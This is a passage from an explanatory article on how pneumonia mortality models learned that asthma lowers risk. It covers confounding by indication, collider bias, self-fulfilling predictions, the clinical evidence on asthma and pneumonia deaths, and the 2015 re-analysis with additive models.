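Soon afterwards, in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed explaining the predictions of models such as neural networks by showing the past patients whom the trained model treats as most similar to the new one. This suits doctors, who are used to reasoning from earlier cases, but it would be a poor way of catching the asthma error. For an asthmatic whom the network rated as safe, the method would show other patients it rated as safe. Nearly all of them would have survived, so the doctor would see apparently good evidence for sending the patient home.

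According to Caruana and colleagues, the project team decided to use only models that people could understand, such as logistic regression, even if they were less accurate. This sacrificed little accuracy on the MedisGroups data, because no method clearly outperformed the others in the 1997 comparison.

The papers from the time don't record the decision not to use the neural networks. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues still hoped that future research would get the network to work with fewer variables, and they suggested using one of the other methods to choose them. They also outlined a trial of a decision aid, without settling on a model. Some physicians, chosen at random, would have access to the aid and others would not. The aid would be considered successful if the physicians with access treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well as the others. Such a trial would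 have tested the aid's advice, including any bad advice about asthmatics, but patients would have borne the risk. In 2005, some of the same researchers returned to the PORT data and estimated the savings from using a neural network to make admission decisions. The earlier decision seems to have applied to the planned trial, and it didn't stop the group from working on neural networks.

### Did logistic regression learn the same thing?

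Caruana and colleagues wrote that the project's logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its advantage was that the error appeared as a negative weight on asthma, which someone could see and change to zero or a positive number.

The logistic regression in the 1997 comparison came from an earlier study by Fine and others. They started with the variables that were related to death when tested one at a time, added terms for pairs of variables that might act together, and then removed every term that was not statistically significant alongside the rest, which left twenty variables and nine pairs. The pairs, none of which includes asthma, link age with sex, cancer and liver tests; sex with blood pressure, albumin, sodium and blood acidity; and mental state with blood acidity and blood urea nitrogen.

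If asthma was one of the twenty variables kept after pruning, any direct effect it had in this model would therefore come from a single weight that is the same for every patient, and the correction would be as simple as the 2015 paper suggests. Otherwise, the model had no asthma weight to correct, and the 2015 statement must refer to another logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues don't say which one they mean, and the project trained several, including PCLR, which had nine variables.

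### The Pneumonia Severity Index

The Pneumonia Severity Index, which Fine and colleagues published in 1997, was the tool that reached ordinary practice. Fine also co-wrote both papers on RL/OP, and he and his colleagues derived the index from the same 14,199 MedisGroups patients. The index is simple enough to work out on paper, as the project's clinicians had wanted.

The index has two steps. The first puts patients straight into the lowest of five risk classes, without laboratory tests, if they are aged 50 or under, have no confusion or seriously abnormal vital signs, and have none of five illnesses: cancer, liver disease, congestive heart failure, cerebrovascular disease and kidney disease. The second gives everyone else points. Patients get one point for each year of age, minus ten for women, and ten more if they live in a nursing home. The five illnesses also add points, as do confusion,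 fast breathing, low blood pressure, an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, and seven results from blood tests and the chest X-ray.

Asthma is not on the list, so an asthmatic gets the same score as any other patient with the same age and findings. Asthma can't lower her score and so lead to her being sent home, but it doesn't raise her score either. If the project's doctors were right that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, her physician has to account for the extra risk separately.

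Fine and colleagues tested the index on about 38,000 other inpatients and on the 2,287 patients of the PORT study, 944 of whom doctors had treated at home. Of the 1,575 PORT patients in the three lowest classes, seven died. The PORT results are better evidence about home treatment than the MedisGroups records, because some of these patients were treated at home. But their doctors had chosen who went home, and presumably kept in hospital the low-scoring patients who worried them. The results therefore show that the index works well when doctors can overrule it, but not what would happen if everyone with a low score went home.

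A few years later, Marrie and colleagues ran a trial in Canada like the one Cooper and colleagues had outlined, but assigned whole hospitals instead of individual physicians. They reported in 2000 that hospitals assigned to a treatment plan that included the index admitted fewer low-risk patients than hospitals that provided usual care, and that patients in the first group did about as well as those in the second.

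## Why a correct correlation gives wrong advice about admission

Using predictions of death in hospital to justify sending patients home requires assuming that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. The Pittsburgh researchers stated this assumption in both of their papers, but it is probably false for asthmatics.

### The home-treatment assumption

Cooper and colleagues assumed in 1997 that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low one at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated a stricter version in 1995, that low-risk patients would have a death rate no higher at home than in hospital. A patient whose risk rises from 0.3% in hospital to 0.8% at home fits the 1997 assumption but not the 1995 one. The 1995 paper also assumed that low-risk patients would do well in other ways, such as recovering from their symptoms and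 returning to their usual activities.

The researchers made this assumption for practical reasons. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the most accurate predictions would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home. They ruled it out as unethical because it would probably send home some severely ill patients whom doctors would have admitted and who would have done better in hospital.

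As with the hundred patients with weak hearts, the assumption is wrong when a low death rate comes from good treatment rather than mild illness. If intensive care kept the asthmatics alive, as the project's doctors thought likely, the assumption is also wrong for the patients covered by the asthma rule.

*The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) uses asthma as its example of how the 1997 assumption was false. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes the problem as applying a model to the wrong question. Both papers assume that asthmatics got better care, a clinical claim that needs its own evidence.

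The same gap appears in newer medical models. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a treatment in which a machine takes over work from the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

### Two risks for each patient

Statisticians write this problem down with potential outcomes, meaning the outcomes a patient would have under each treatment she might get. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, use this notation and take the asthma case as their opening example. Let Y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she lives, and let Y[a] be her outcome under treatment a. Every pneumonia patient then has a Y[hospital] and a Y[home], but only one of them ever happens. For a patient with findings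 x, the physician needs to know two risks:

P(Y[hospital] = 1 | x) and P(Y[home] = 1 | x)

Admission lowers a patient's risk of death by the difference between her risk if she is not admitted and her risk if she is. The 1997 assumption is, in effect, that any patient whose risk is very low with admission would also have a very low risk without it.

The Pittsburgh models instead estimated the observed risk among admitted patients, P(Y = 1 | x), which van Geloven and colleagues call the risk "under current care". This is not exactly the first of the two risks either, because "hospital" covers both ordinary wards and intensive care, and the share of patients treated in each varies by kind of patient.

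Schulam and Saria give two conditions under which the risk under a stated treatment can be estimated from ordinary records. The first is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of a patient who got treatment a is the outcome she has under a. The second is that there are no unmeasured confounders, which means that among patients with the same recorded findings, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would do under either treatment. If both conditions hold, the death rate among patients with the same findings who got treatment a is the rate that all patients with those findings would have had under a. Even then, the MedisGroups records could not be used to estimate the risk of treatment at home.

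The error was in the choice of what to predict. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, points out that this can happen even when the data are accurate. The hospitals presumably counted their deaths correctly, and the models predicted them well. Tal notes that this sort of mismatch often arises because doctors rightly give more care to those who need it.

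In Tal's view, the physicians wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone got the same care. That measure would remove the advantage asthmatics got from intensive care, but it isn't enough for deciding on admission, which depends on the difference between a patient's risk in hospital and at home. A patient close to death from cancer may have a very high risk in both places, and so may gain little from being admitted.

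### An invented example: 1,000 asthmatics

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hospital's records contain 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. Doctors put most of the asthmatics in intensive care and gave everyone else ordinary hospital care.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics | Intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthmatics | Ordinary hospital care | 100 | 15 | 15% |
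| All asthmatics | As above | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Other patients | Ordinary hospital care | 9,000 | 990 | 11% |

A logistic regression that uses only asthma will give it a weight equal to the log odds ratio, which is the difference in the log odds of death between patients with and without asthma. The 6% risk with asthma is −2.75 in log odds and the 11% risk without it is −2.09, so the weight is −0.66. This negative weight is the asthma rule, and it describes these patients correctly.

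Now suppose all 1,000 asthmatics had received ordinary care and had died at the same 15% rate as the 100 who actually received it. In log odds, 15% is −1.73, and the weight on asthma would be +0.36. Only the care has changed, but asthma would now raise the predicted risk instead of lowering it.

Suppose next that the hospital starts sending home every patient with a predicted risk below 8%, and that 20% of asthmatics die when treated at home. All the asthmatics go home, while the other patients, whose predicted risk is 11%, stay in hospital. Of every 1,000 asthmatics, 200 now die instead of 60, so relying on a prediction that was accurate when the hospital made it causes 140 extra deaths.

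The project's clinicians wanted a much stricter threshold, about 1%, and a real model would combine asthma with many other findings. The asthma weight can still cause harm under those conditions. If a patient's other findings put her predicted risk at 1.9%, she is above the threshold for going home. A weight of −0.66 for asthma lowers her predicted risk to just under 1%, so she is sent home. A weight of +0.36 would have raised it to 2.7%.

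### Confounding by indication

The figure of +0.36 depends on the 100 asthmatics in ordinary care being a fair sample of all 1,000. They may well not be, because doctors don't choose patients for intensive care at random. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* says that confounding by indication occurs when some condition or characteristic of the patient affects both the chance of getting a treatment and the outcome. It is a particular problem in critical care. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* explains that doctors there often choose treatments based on how ill the patient is, so a treatment can look harmful merely because the sickest patients get it.

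Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand study of over 400,000 people that produced a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The model predicts an 11% risk for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and isn't included in the model. The lower prediction doesn't mean that the woman would be safer if she stopped taking her medication.

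In the invented example, this kind of confounding could bias the answer in either direction. If doctors chose the sicker asthmatics for intensive care, the 900 might have died at a rate of 20% in ordinary care. Then 195 of the 1,000 would have died, and the weight on asthma would be +0.67. But if doctors kept the 100 out of intensive care because they seemed too frail to benefit, the 900 might have died at a rate of only 9% in ordinary care. The overall rate would then be 9.6%, and the weight would still be negative, at −0.15. The sign changes when the 900 have an ordinary-care risk of about 10.6%. So we couldn't tell from records of who went to intensive care whether asthma is dangerous under equal care, unless the records also included the information doctors used to choose.

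The error in the pneumonia records is the reverse of the one in PREDICT, where a dangerous condition makes a useful treatment look harmful. It is usually explained as the effect of a useful treatment, which made asthma look harmless even though it is dangerous for pneumonia patients.

Asthma may even have caused the lower risk of death in those 78 hospitals. If a history of asthma got patients into intensive care, and intensive care saved more of them than asthma killed, then having asthma helped pneumonia patients survive on balance. That benefit would disappear if a hospital used asthma as a reason to withhold intensive care.

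Confounding by indication also limits what the project could have learned from its second dataset. Cooper and colleagues planned to use the PORT study to predict outcomes separately for inpatients and outpatients, but doctors had chosen which patients went home. An asthmatic outpatient in the PORT data may have had an unusually mild case, so her good outcome would be weak evidence that an asthmatic whom doctors wanted to admit would do well at home. Statistical methods can adjust for these choices only to the extent that the records contain the doctors' reasons.

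### Selection by admission

Asthma can look protective in the records even if asthmatics got the same care as everyone else. Doctors who regard asthma as a danger sign may admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom they would otherwise have sent home. These mild cases then lower the death rate among hospitalized asthmatics.

A second invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other patients come to emergency departments with pneumonia. In each group, 800 have a mild case with a 1% risk of death and 200 have a severe case with a 21% risk. Asthma doesn't change anyone's risk, and all inpatients get the same care. Doctors admit every severe case, three quarters of the mild cases with asthma, and one quarter of the mild cases without it.

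| | Asthmatics | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases admitted | 600 | 200 |
| Severe cases admitted | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths among mild cases | 6 | 2 |
| Deaths among severe cases | 42 | 42 |
| Death rate of all those admitted | 48 of 800, or 6% | 44 of 400, or 11% |

These death rates are the same as in the first example, so a program that uses only asthma would learn the same weight of −0.66. The two rates don't show whether asthmatics were well treated or just less ill.

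Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a common effect of two causes. Here it is admission, which asthma and severe illness each make more likely. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that studying only patients who share the common effect can create a link between its causes. Inpatients with asthma tend to be less severely ill than those without it, because a patient with neither asthma nor severe illness would probably not have been admitted. Berkson described the problem in 1946, and *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* also calls it admission-rate bias.

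Collider bias can be strong enough to reverse a real association, according to *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, which discusses studies restricted to hospitalized patients. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* mentions this bias as a suggested explanation for the "obesity paradox", in which obesity seems to protect older or chronically ill people although it goes with higher mortality in the general population. *Investigation of potential collider bias in estimating the association between long-term exposure to air pollution and COVID-19 mortality* used register data to examine the effect of including only infected or only hospitalized people. These restrictions tended to make the link between air pollution and death look too weak, and for fine particles the bias seemed stronger among hospitalized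 people than among infected ones.

In the pneumonia records, the bias depends on how much of the severity the variables capture. A model that could tell mild cases from severe ones perfectly would show that asthma makes no difference in the second example. The 46 variables capture much of the severity, but not everything a doctor sees, such as how hard a patient is working to breathe. If the project's doctors are right that asthmatics go for help sooner, that could add to the bias, because patients who come in early may be less ill in ways the variables miss.

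Selection and better care have different consequences for the admission decision. In the second example, the 600 mildly ill asthmatics could safely have gone home if their risk at home was also 1%. But the asthma weight would lower the predicted risk of the 200 severely ill asthmatics too, and they are in as much danger as anyone else with a severe case.

The other variables in a model can also distort the weight on asthma. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a British model of death from COVID-19, based on more than 17 million patient records, in which current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. A likely reason is that the model also included lung diseases that smoking causes, so part of the harm from smoking was counted as harm from those diseases. The researchers who built it had warned against a causal reading, but French policy-makers nearly left smokers out of measures to shield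 vulnerable people. The pneumonia data similarly include wheezing and blood levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide, all of which asthma can affect, so the asthma weight in a model that uses them may reflect only part of the danger of asthma.

### Why testing on held-out patients does not help

Suppose the hospital in the first example sets aside 30% of its records for testing, including those of 300 asthmatics. The model predicts that 18 of them (6%) will die, and about 18 did. The test confirms the prediction, as it would with any random split of the same records.

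A safer model would do worse on this test. If it gave asthmatics the 15% risk of death they face under ordinary care, it would predict 45 deaths among the 300, two and a half times as many as occurred. A researcher who chose the more accurate model would pick the one whose predictions favor sending asthmatics home.

Even a model that predicted exactly which patients would die in hospital, and so had an AUC of 1, would not solve the problem. It would correctly identify 940 of the 1,000 asthmatics as survivors, and the hospital would send them home. If 200 of the 1,000 would die at home, including the 60 who would also die in hospital, then 140 of the 940 sent home would die. This is the same number of extra deaths as before.

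*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version of this for a simple case with two groups of patients and one treatment. Whether a model helps or harms depends on how it changes treatment and on what the treatment does for each group, not on the model's accuracy on past patients, whether from the same hospital or others.

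The harm would show up only after the hospital started using the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC falls when a beneficial treatment that all patients used to get is given only to those at high predicted risk. In the asthma case, that treatment is hospital care. In the first example, a model that used only asthma would have an AUC of 0.52 before the change, because asthma alone barely predicts who will die. Afterwards, the patients it rates as safer would die more often than the rest, and its AUC would be 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

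A falling AUC is not a reliable sign that a model is doing harm. If nobody used to get the treatment and doctors now give it to patients at high predicted risk, more of those patients survive, and the AUC falls because the model has helped them. The researchers also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed death rates both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed outcomes. Either doctors did not change treatment, or they changed it only for patients on whom it had no effect.

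Retraining the model on newer records wouldn't fix the problem for long either. In the example, the new records would show a 20% death rate among asthmatics, so the next version would recommend admitting them. If doctors then went back to putting most of them in intensive care, the death rate would return to 6%, and the version after that would recommend sending them home again. Using a prediction to choose a treatment can make the prediction wrong, a general problem that van Geloven and colleagues call the prediction paradox.

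### The difference from an accidental mark in an image

Models that read medical images sometimes rely on cues that have nothing to do with the disease. For example, if a hospital with many pneumonia patients puts a small metal marker in the corner of its chest X-rays and a hospital with few doesn't, a program trained on images from both could learn to predict pneumonia from the marker. Lasko and colleagues write that a powerful model can learn the significance of which machine took an X-ray, and can identify which hospital a patient's data came from. Other researchers call such cues shortcuts.

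This kind of shortcut usually fails on new data. At a third hospital that puts markers on all its X-rays, or on none, the marker is useless and accuracy drops. According to Lasko and colleagues, developers often respond by adding the new hospital's data to the training set. Accuracy there recovers, but at yet another hospital it can be almost as bad as guessing.

The asthma pattern is more likely than the marker to hold at other hospitals, because it comes from a practice that doctors in many places may follow for the same good reason. The MedisGroups records already covered 78 hospitals, and a test at a 79th would probably have confirmed the pattern if doctors there treated and admitted asthmatics in much the same way. Like the marker, the pattern would weaken at a hospital with different practices. Where practices are the same, it holds until someone uses it to decide who goes home. Images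 from more hospitals can show that the marker is an accident, but more records of asthmatics in intensive care would only make the estimate of their 6% risk more precise.

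## What clinical studies say about asthma and death from pneumonia

The usual explanation of the asthma rule is that most asthmatics with pneumonia went straight to intensive care, and that this care brought their death rate below the average. Caruana and colleagues stated both claims as facts in 2015 without citing clinical evidence, and their data didn't record treatment. Clinical studies can test parts of the explanation, although none covers the MedisGroups hospitals in 1987 and 1988.

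### Deaths among asthmatics in hospital

The largest study found that hospital patients with asthma die of infections much less often than others. In *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, Zein and Erzurum report that their Cleveland Clinic team compared 23,386 asthmatics with 203,603 other patients from a 20% sample of US hospital discharges in 2012. All had pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a skin infection, and the team excluded current and former smokers. The asthmatics' odds of dying in hospital were 0.41 times those of the others (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.45), according to Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017). The team adjusted for age, sex, race, income and other illnesses. The figure pools the three infections, but Zein and Erzurum report a lower risk for asthmatics in each.

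Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, looked at pneumonia alone and found an even larger gap. They used records of every hospital stay in Switzerland between 2002 and 2010 to pair 2,700 asthmatics with 2,700 patients who had no chronic lung disease, matched on age, sex and month of admission. Among the asthmatics, 1.4% died in hospital (about 38 deaths), compared with 4.8% of the others (about 130). The odds ratio is roughly 0.28, and they gave no confidence interval for it.

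They did not match patients on other illnesses, because too few would have had a match. They argued that this could only have made the asthmatics' advantage look smaller, since the asthmatics averaged 1.7 on the Charlson index, a weighted count of serious illnesses, and the others averaged 0.7. But the index normally gives one point for chronic lung disease, so asthma itself may account for the whole difference.

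A smaller study found no advantage. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients over 12 years, 139 of them asthmatic. The asthmatics were nine years younger on average and less severely ill on admission, yet their mortality was similar to the other patients'. At face value, this counts against any protective effect, because younger and less ill patients should have done better. But chance could easily hide an effect in a group this small. At the Swiss death rates, about seven of the 139 would die without the advantage and two with it.

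### Catching pneumonia and dying of it

Asthma also affects who gets pneumonia. Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease*, note that they had earlier found a higher risk of serious infection with pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, among asthmatics. If asthmatics caught pneumonia twice as often as other people but died half as often when they did, their overall chance of dying from pneumonia would be about the same as anyone else's. The Pittsburgh doctors could therefore have been right to regard asthma as a risk factor even if the records were accurate about the lower death rate among asthmatics with pneumonia. The models had to predict only the risk of dying once a patient had pneumonia.

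Some results combine the risk from asthma with the risk from pneumonia. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, a national cohort study, reports that asthmatics who had pneumonia died at 1.56 times the rate of a control group without asthma (95% interval 1.42 to 1.70). The controls do not appear to have been pneumonia patients, so much of the difference may come from pneumonia rather than asthma, and the result may not contradict the asthma rule.

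### Intensive care

None of these studies measured how many asthmatics went directly to intensive care on arrival. Those that counted intensive-care admissions at any point in the illness give the usual explanation little support. In the US data, asthmatics had lower odds of going to intensive care than other patients, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.80 (0.64 to 0.99). Zein and Erzurum also found that asthmatics had shorter hospital stays that cost less, which would be unexpected if they had been treated unusually aggressively.

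The asthmatics may have needed intensive care less because they were less ill. They developed sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection, less often. Because the team adjusted for other illnesses but not for the severity of the infection, an asthmatic might still have been admitted to intensive care more readily than an equally ill patient without asthma.

Almirall, Bolíbar and colleagues (2013), in *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases*, used a register of pneumonia cases, including patients treated at home, from a population of 859,033 in eastern Spain over a year beginning in November 1999. Of 256 asthmatics, 88 were in hospital at some point and eight were in intensive care. Those eight were 3% of all the asthmatics and 9% of those in hospital, so asthmatics in this survey were not usually treated in intensive care.

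The study by Dhillon and colleagues is the closest to the Pittsburgh records in time and place. They studied residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who had serious pneumococcal disease between 1964 and 1983, and found no significant difference between asthmatics and others in admissions to intensive care or days spent there, but only 11 of the patients had asthma. Practice in the 78 MedisGroups hospitals may have differed from practice in all these studies, so the doctors' guess could still be right there.

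The claim that intensive care saved the asthmatics is harder to test. One approach is to compare only patients who are already in intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. After adjustment, the death rate with stable asthma was 0.65 times as high as without asthma (0.44 to 0.97).

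Greater access to intensive care can't directly explain asthmatics' advantage over other intensive-care patients, but it could do so indirectly if doctors move asthmatics there earlier in their illness. The asthmatics in this study did have a slightly lower median severity score, 43 against 46. Separating the effect of the care from the choice of patients would require comparing asthmatics who were equally ill on arrival, some treated in intensive care and others on a ward, and none of these studies did that.

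### Other explanations

Several explanations other than better care could produce the same pattern in hospital records. The table lists a finding that would favor each one over better care.

| Explanation | Finding that would favor it over better care |
|---|---|
| Asthmatics are younger | The advantage disappears among patients of the same age |
| They come in earlier | It disappears among patients who have been ill for the same number of days |
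| Doctors admit them with milder pneumonia | It disappears when researchers count deaths among everyone with pneumonia, including those treated at home |
| Inhaled steroids protect them | Only asthmatics who already use the steroids do better, even when all get the same hospital care |
| Hospitals code asthma attacks as pneumonia | It disappears when researchers include only pneumonia confirmed by X-ray |
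| Staff miss asthma in the sickest patients | It disappears when researchers identify asthmatics from records made before the pneumonia |
| Asthma changes the immune response | It persists among equally ill patients who all get the same care, at home or in hospital |

Age alone is the easiest explanation to rule out. The Swiss researchers matched on age and the American team adjusted for it, and both still found large differences. The 2015 model of the Pittsburgh records also included age. Age may still have contributed to the original rule, which mentioned only asthma.

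The best evidence on early arrival at hospital comes from patients with influenza rather than pneumonia in general. Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues (2012), in *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, studied 1,520 patients in 75 UK hospitals during the 2009–10 pandemic. About 11% of the asthmatics died or needed intensive or high-dependency care, compared with 20% of the other patients, an odds ratio of 0.51 (0.36 to 0.72). More of the asthmatics had reached hospital within four days of their first symptoms (65% against 53%), and far more had been using inhaled steroids (53% against 4.5%). Early arrival and steroid use were each associated with better outcomes.

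Myles and colleagues concluded that early admission and inhaled steroids explained most of the difference, but adjustment moved the odds ratio only from 0.51 to 0.62, which is less than a third of the way to no difference in log odds. The adjusted result is no longer statistically significant, partly because its confidence interval is wider (0.36 to 1.05).

Dusemund and colleagues used a different comparison to check whether early attention was responsible. Patients with heart failure also see doctors often and have reason to seek help quickly, so they should benefit too. But 12.5% of them died, compared with 9.4% of their matched controls. The researchers took this as indirect evidence that something else was helping the asthmatics. The result also counts against the intensive-care explanation, since doctors presumably regard heart failure as a danger sign as well. Still, heart failure may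 be so dangerous that early and aggressive care reduces the extra deaths without eliminating them.

The evidence is mixed on whether asthmatics have milder pneumonia when they are admitted. Terraneo and colleagues found that asthmatics were less severely ill by the usual scores. In the influenza study, asthmatics were more breathless on arrival and more of them needed oxygen (36% against 26%), while about 17% of each group had pneumonia. Myles and colleagues therefore doubted that hospitals had a lower threshold for admitting asthmatics. But asthma itself causes breathlessness and low oxygen, so the asthmatics could have looked worse while having a milder infection.

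The influenza study also gives the strongest support for inhaled steroids, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.34 (0.18 to 0.66) for death or intensive care. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* notes that only asthmatics benefited, which suggests that the steroids were not protecting against influenza itself. Neither of the Spanish-led pneumonia studies found better outcomes in asthmatics who used inhaled steroids than in those who did not, although Almirall and colleagues had only 22 asthmatic users.

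Perhaps the steroids were controlling the asthma. Myles and colleagues suggest that some asthmatics were in hospital because a virus had set off an asthma attack, which hospitals can treat effectively, rather than because the infection itself was severe. If hospitals code such attacks as pneumonia, asthmatics will seem to survive pneumonia unusually well. This could have affected the Swiss and American studies, which both relied on diagnosis codes. Terraneo and colleagues, who studied patients prospectively, found no survival advantage for asthmatics, as one would expect if coding were the cause, but their study was small. The MedisGroups records include whether the chest X-ray showed an infiltrate, a shadow typical of pneumonia, so anyone with access to them could repeat the comparison using only patients who had one.

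Missing diagnoses, a known weakness of the MedisGroups records, could have a similar effect in other hospital databases. If staff omit asthma when a very ill patient has many more urgent diagnoses, patients with recorded asthma would appear to survive every kind of infection better. This fits the American results for urinary and skin infections, which special attention to patients' lungs would not easily explain.

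Zein and Erzurum favor a biological explanation that also fits those results, in which the chronic inflammation in asthma keeps the immune system primed to clear infections quickly. Studies of COVID-19 give this idea mixed support. Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) reports that asthmatics had 35% lower odds of death than patients with no airway disease. Patients with high counts of eosinophils, white blood cells involved in many cases of asthma, also had lower odds. But *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven COVID-19 studies with 10,136 patients and found an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.68 to 1.10), which is compatible with no effect.

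### Asthmatics treated at home

Caruana and colleagues also wrote that asthmatics "have much higher risk (if not hospitalized)". The Spanish survey is the only one of these studies that followed asthmatics with pneumonia both in and outside hospital, and it can't confirm or refute this. Of its 256 asthmatics, 168 were not hospitalized. Almirall and colleagues recorded four deaths among all 256 within 30 days but didn't report where those patients were treated. Even if all four had been treated at home, they would make up only 2.4% of the 168. The percentages in the paper imply that the death figures cover only about 220 of the 256 patients.

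Doctors had presumably left the mild cases at home, so the low death rate among them doesn't show what would have happened to the other 88 asthmatics without hospital care. It also doesn't show whether asthma made home treatment riskier, because the paper doesn't include the number of deaths among the survey's 863 patients without asthma or another chronic respiratory disease. The 2015 claim is plausible for an asthmatic whose pneumonia brings on a severe attack, but none of these studies supports the words "much higher" for asthmatics in general.

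### Whether the case against the rule depends on intensive care

The large studies support the finding that asthmatics admitted with pneumonia die less often than other pneumonia inpatients. They don't support the claim that asthmatics usually go to intensive care, and none shows that intensive care causes their lower death rate. The project's doctors were more cautious than the 2015 paper and closer to the evidence.

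The case against using the rule to send patients home holds even if intensive care doesn't explain the lower death rate recorded for asthmatics. If asthmatics did well because they came to hospital early, hospital treatment may still have saved them. If some patients diagnosed with pneumonia were really having asthma attacks, the rule could send home people who needed oxygen and steroids. If staff failed to record asthma in the sickest patients, asthma may not lower the risk at all.

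If asthmatics instead had a protective immune response, it could also work at home. The rule might then be good advice, and ignoring it would lead to some unnecessary admissions. To find out, researchers would have to compare asthmatics with other patients who were equally ill and also treated at home. Without such a study, a physician who followed the rule would be risking a patient's life to avoid a hospital stay.

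## The 2015 re-analysis with additive models, and the problem of editing them

Two decades after the project rejected its neural networks, Caruana returned to the MedisGroups records with new co-authors and a newer kind of model. It was at least as accurate as methods that people can't interpret, yet a person could inspect it one variable at a time. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern in it, along with similar-looking ones, and proposed correcting them by hand. Such a correction takes seconds to make, but it is much harder to know what the corrected value should be, because the records contain no asthmatics treated at home.

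### One curve for each variable

Logistic regression gives a measurement like age a single weight, so each extra year adds the same amount to the log odds of death. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the weight with a curve, which can be flat in one place and steep in another. The 2015 model was a GA2M, which also has terms for some pairs of variables:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

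Here fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and its height at a patient's value is the amount that value adds to her log odds. For a yes-or-no variable such as asthma, the curve is two numbers. Each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two variables together, which can be printed as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, for example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk.

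Many sets of curves would give identical predictions, since raising the whole age curve by 1 and lowering β₀ by 1 leaves every prediction the same. To choose one set, the program centres each term, shifting it so that its average over the training patients is zero. In the invented hospital, where 1,000 of 10,000 patients had asthma and the weight on asthma was −0.66, centring makes the asthma term −0.59 for asthmatics and +0.07 for everyone else. A value below zero therefore means lower risk than average, other things being equal.

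### How the program draws the curves

The training method comes from *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012), which compared ways of fitting GAMs on twelve datasets. The best method combined boosting, which adds many small models in sequence, with bagging, which fits the same small model to many random resamples of the data and averages the results.

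The program starts with every curve flat at zero. It calculates how far the current predictions are from the recorded outcomes, then fits a small decision tree to these errors using a single variable, such as age. Each tree has two to four end points. A tree with two makes one cut, such as "under 67" against "67 or over", and gives each side one value. The program adds the tree to the age curve, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next variable. After many rounds through all the variables, each curve is a staircase of many small steps. Tests on patients held back from training show when to stop.

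On the six datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, these models made about 5% fewer errors on average than GAMs built from splines, the smooth curves statisticians traditionally use. Random forests, which average many large decision trees and can combine variables freely, made about 20% fewer. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) added terms for pairs of variables to the models to close this gap.

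Fitting a full surface for each of the 1,035 possible pairs would take too long, so Lou and colleagues use a shortcut based on the errors that remain after fitting the single-variable curves. For each pair, the program makes one cut on each variable, which divides the patients into four groups, and calculates how much of the remaining error it could remove by giving each group its own average. It tries all positions for the two cuts, keeps the best, and ranks the pairs by the result. They warn that the program can select a false pair when variables are correlated, because one variable can stand in for another that belongs to the pair.

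Caruana and colleagues tested different numbers of pairs on held-out parts of the training set and settled on ten. With the 46 single-variable curves, the model had 56 terms. They trained it on 100 resamples of the patients and drew error bars on each curve to show how much it varied across the resamples.

### Accuracy on the original split

They used the same training and test patients as the 1997 comparison.

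| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees added in sequence) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

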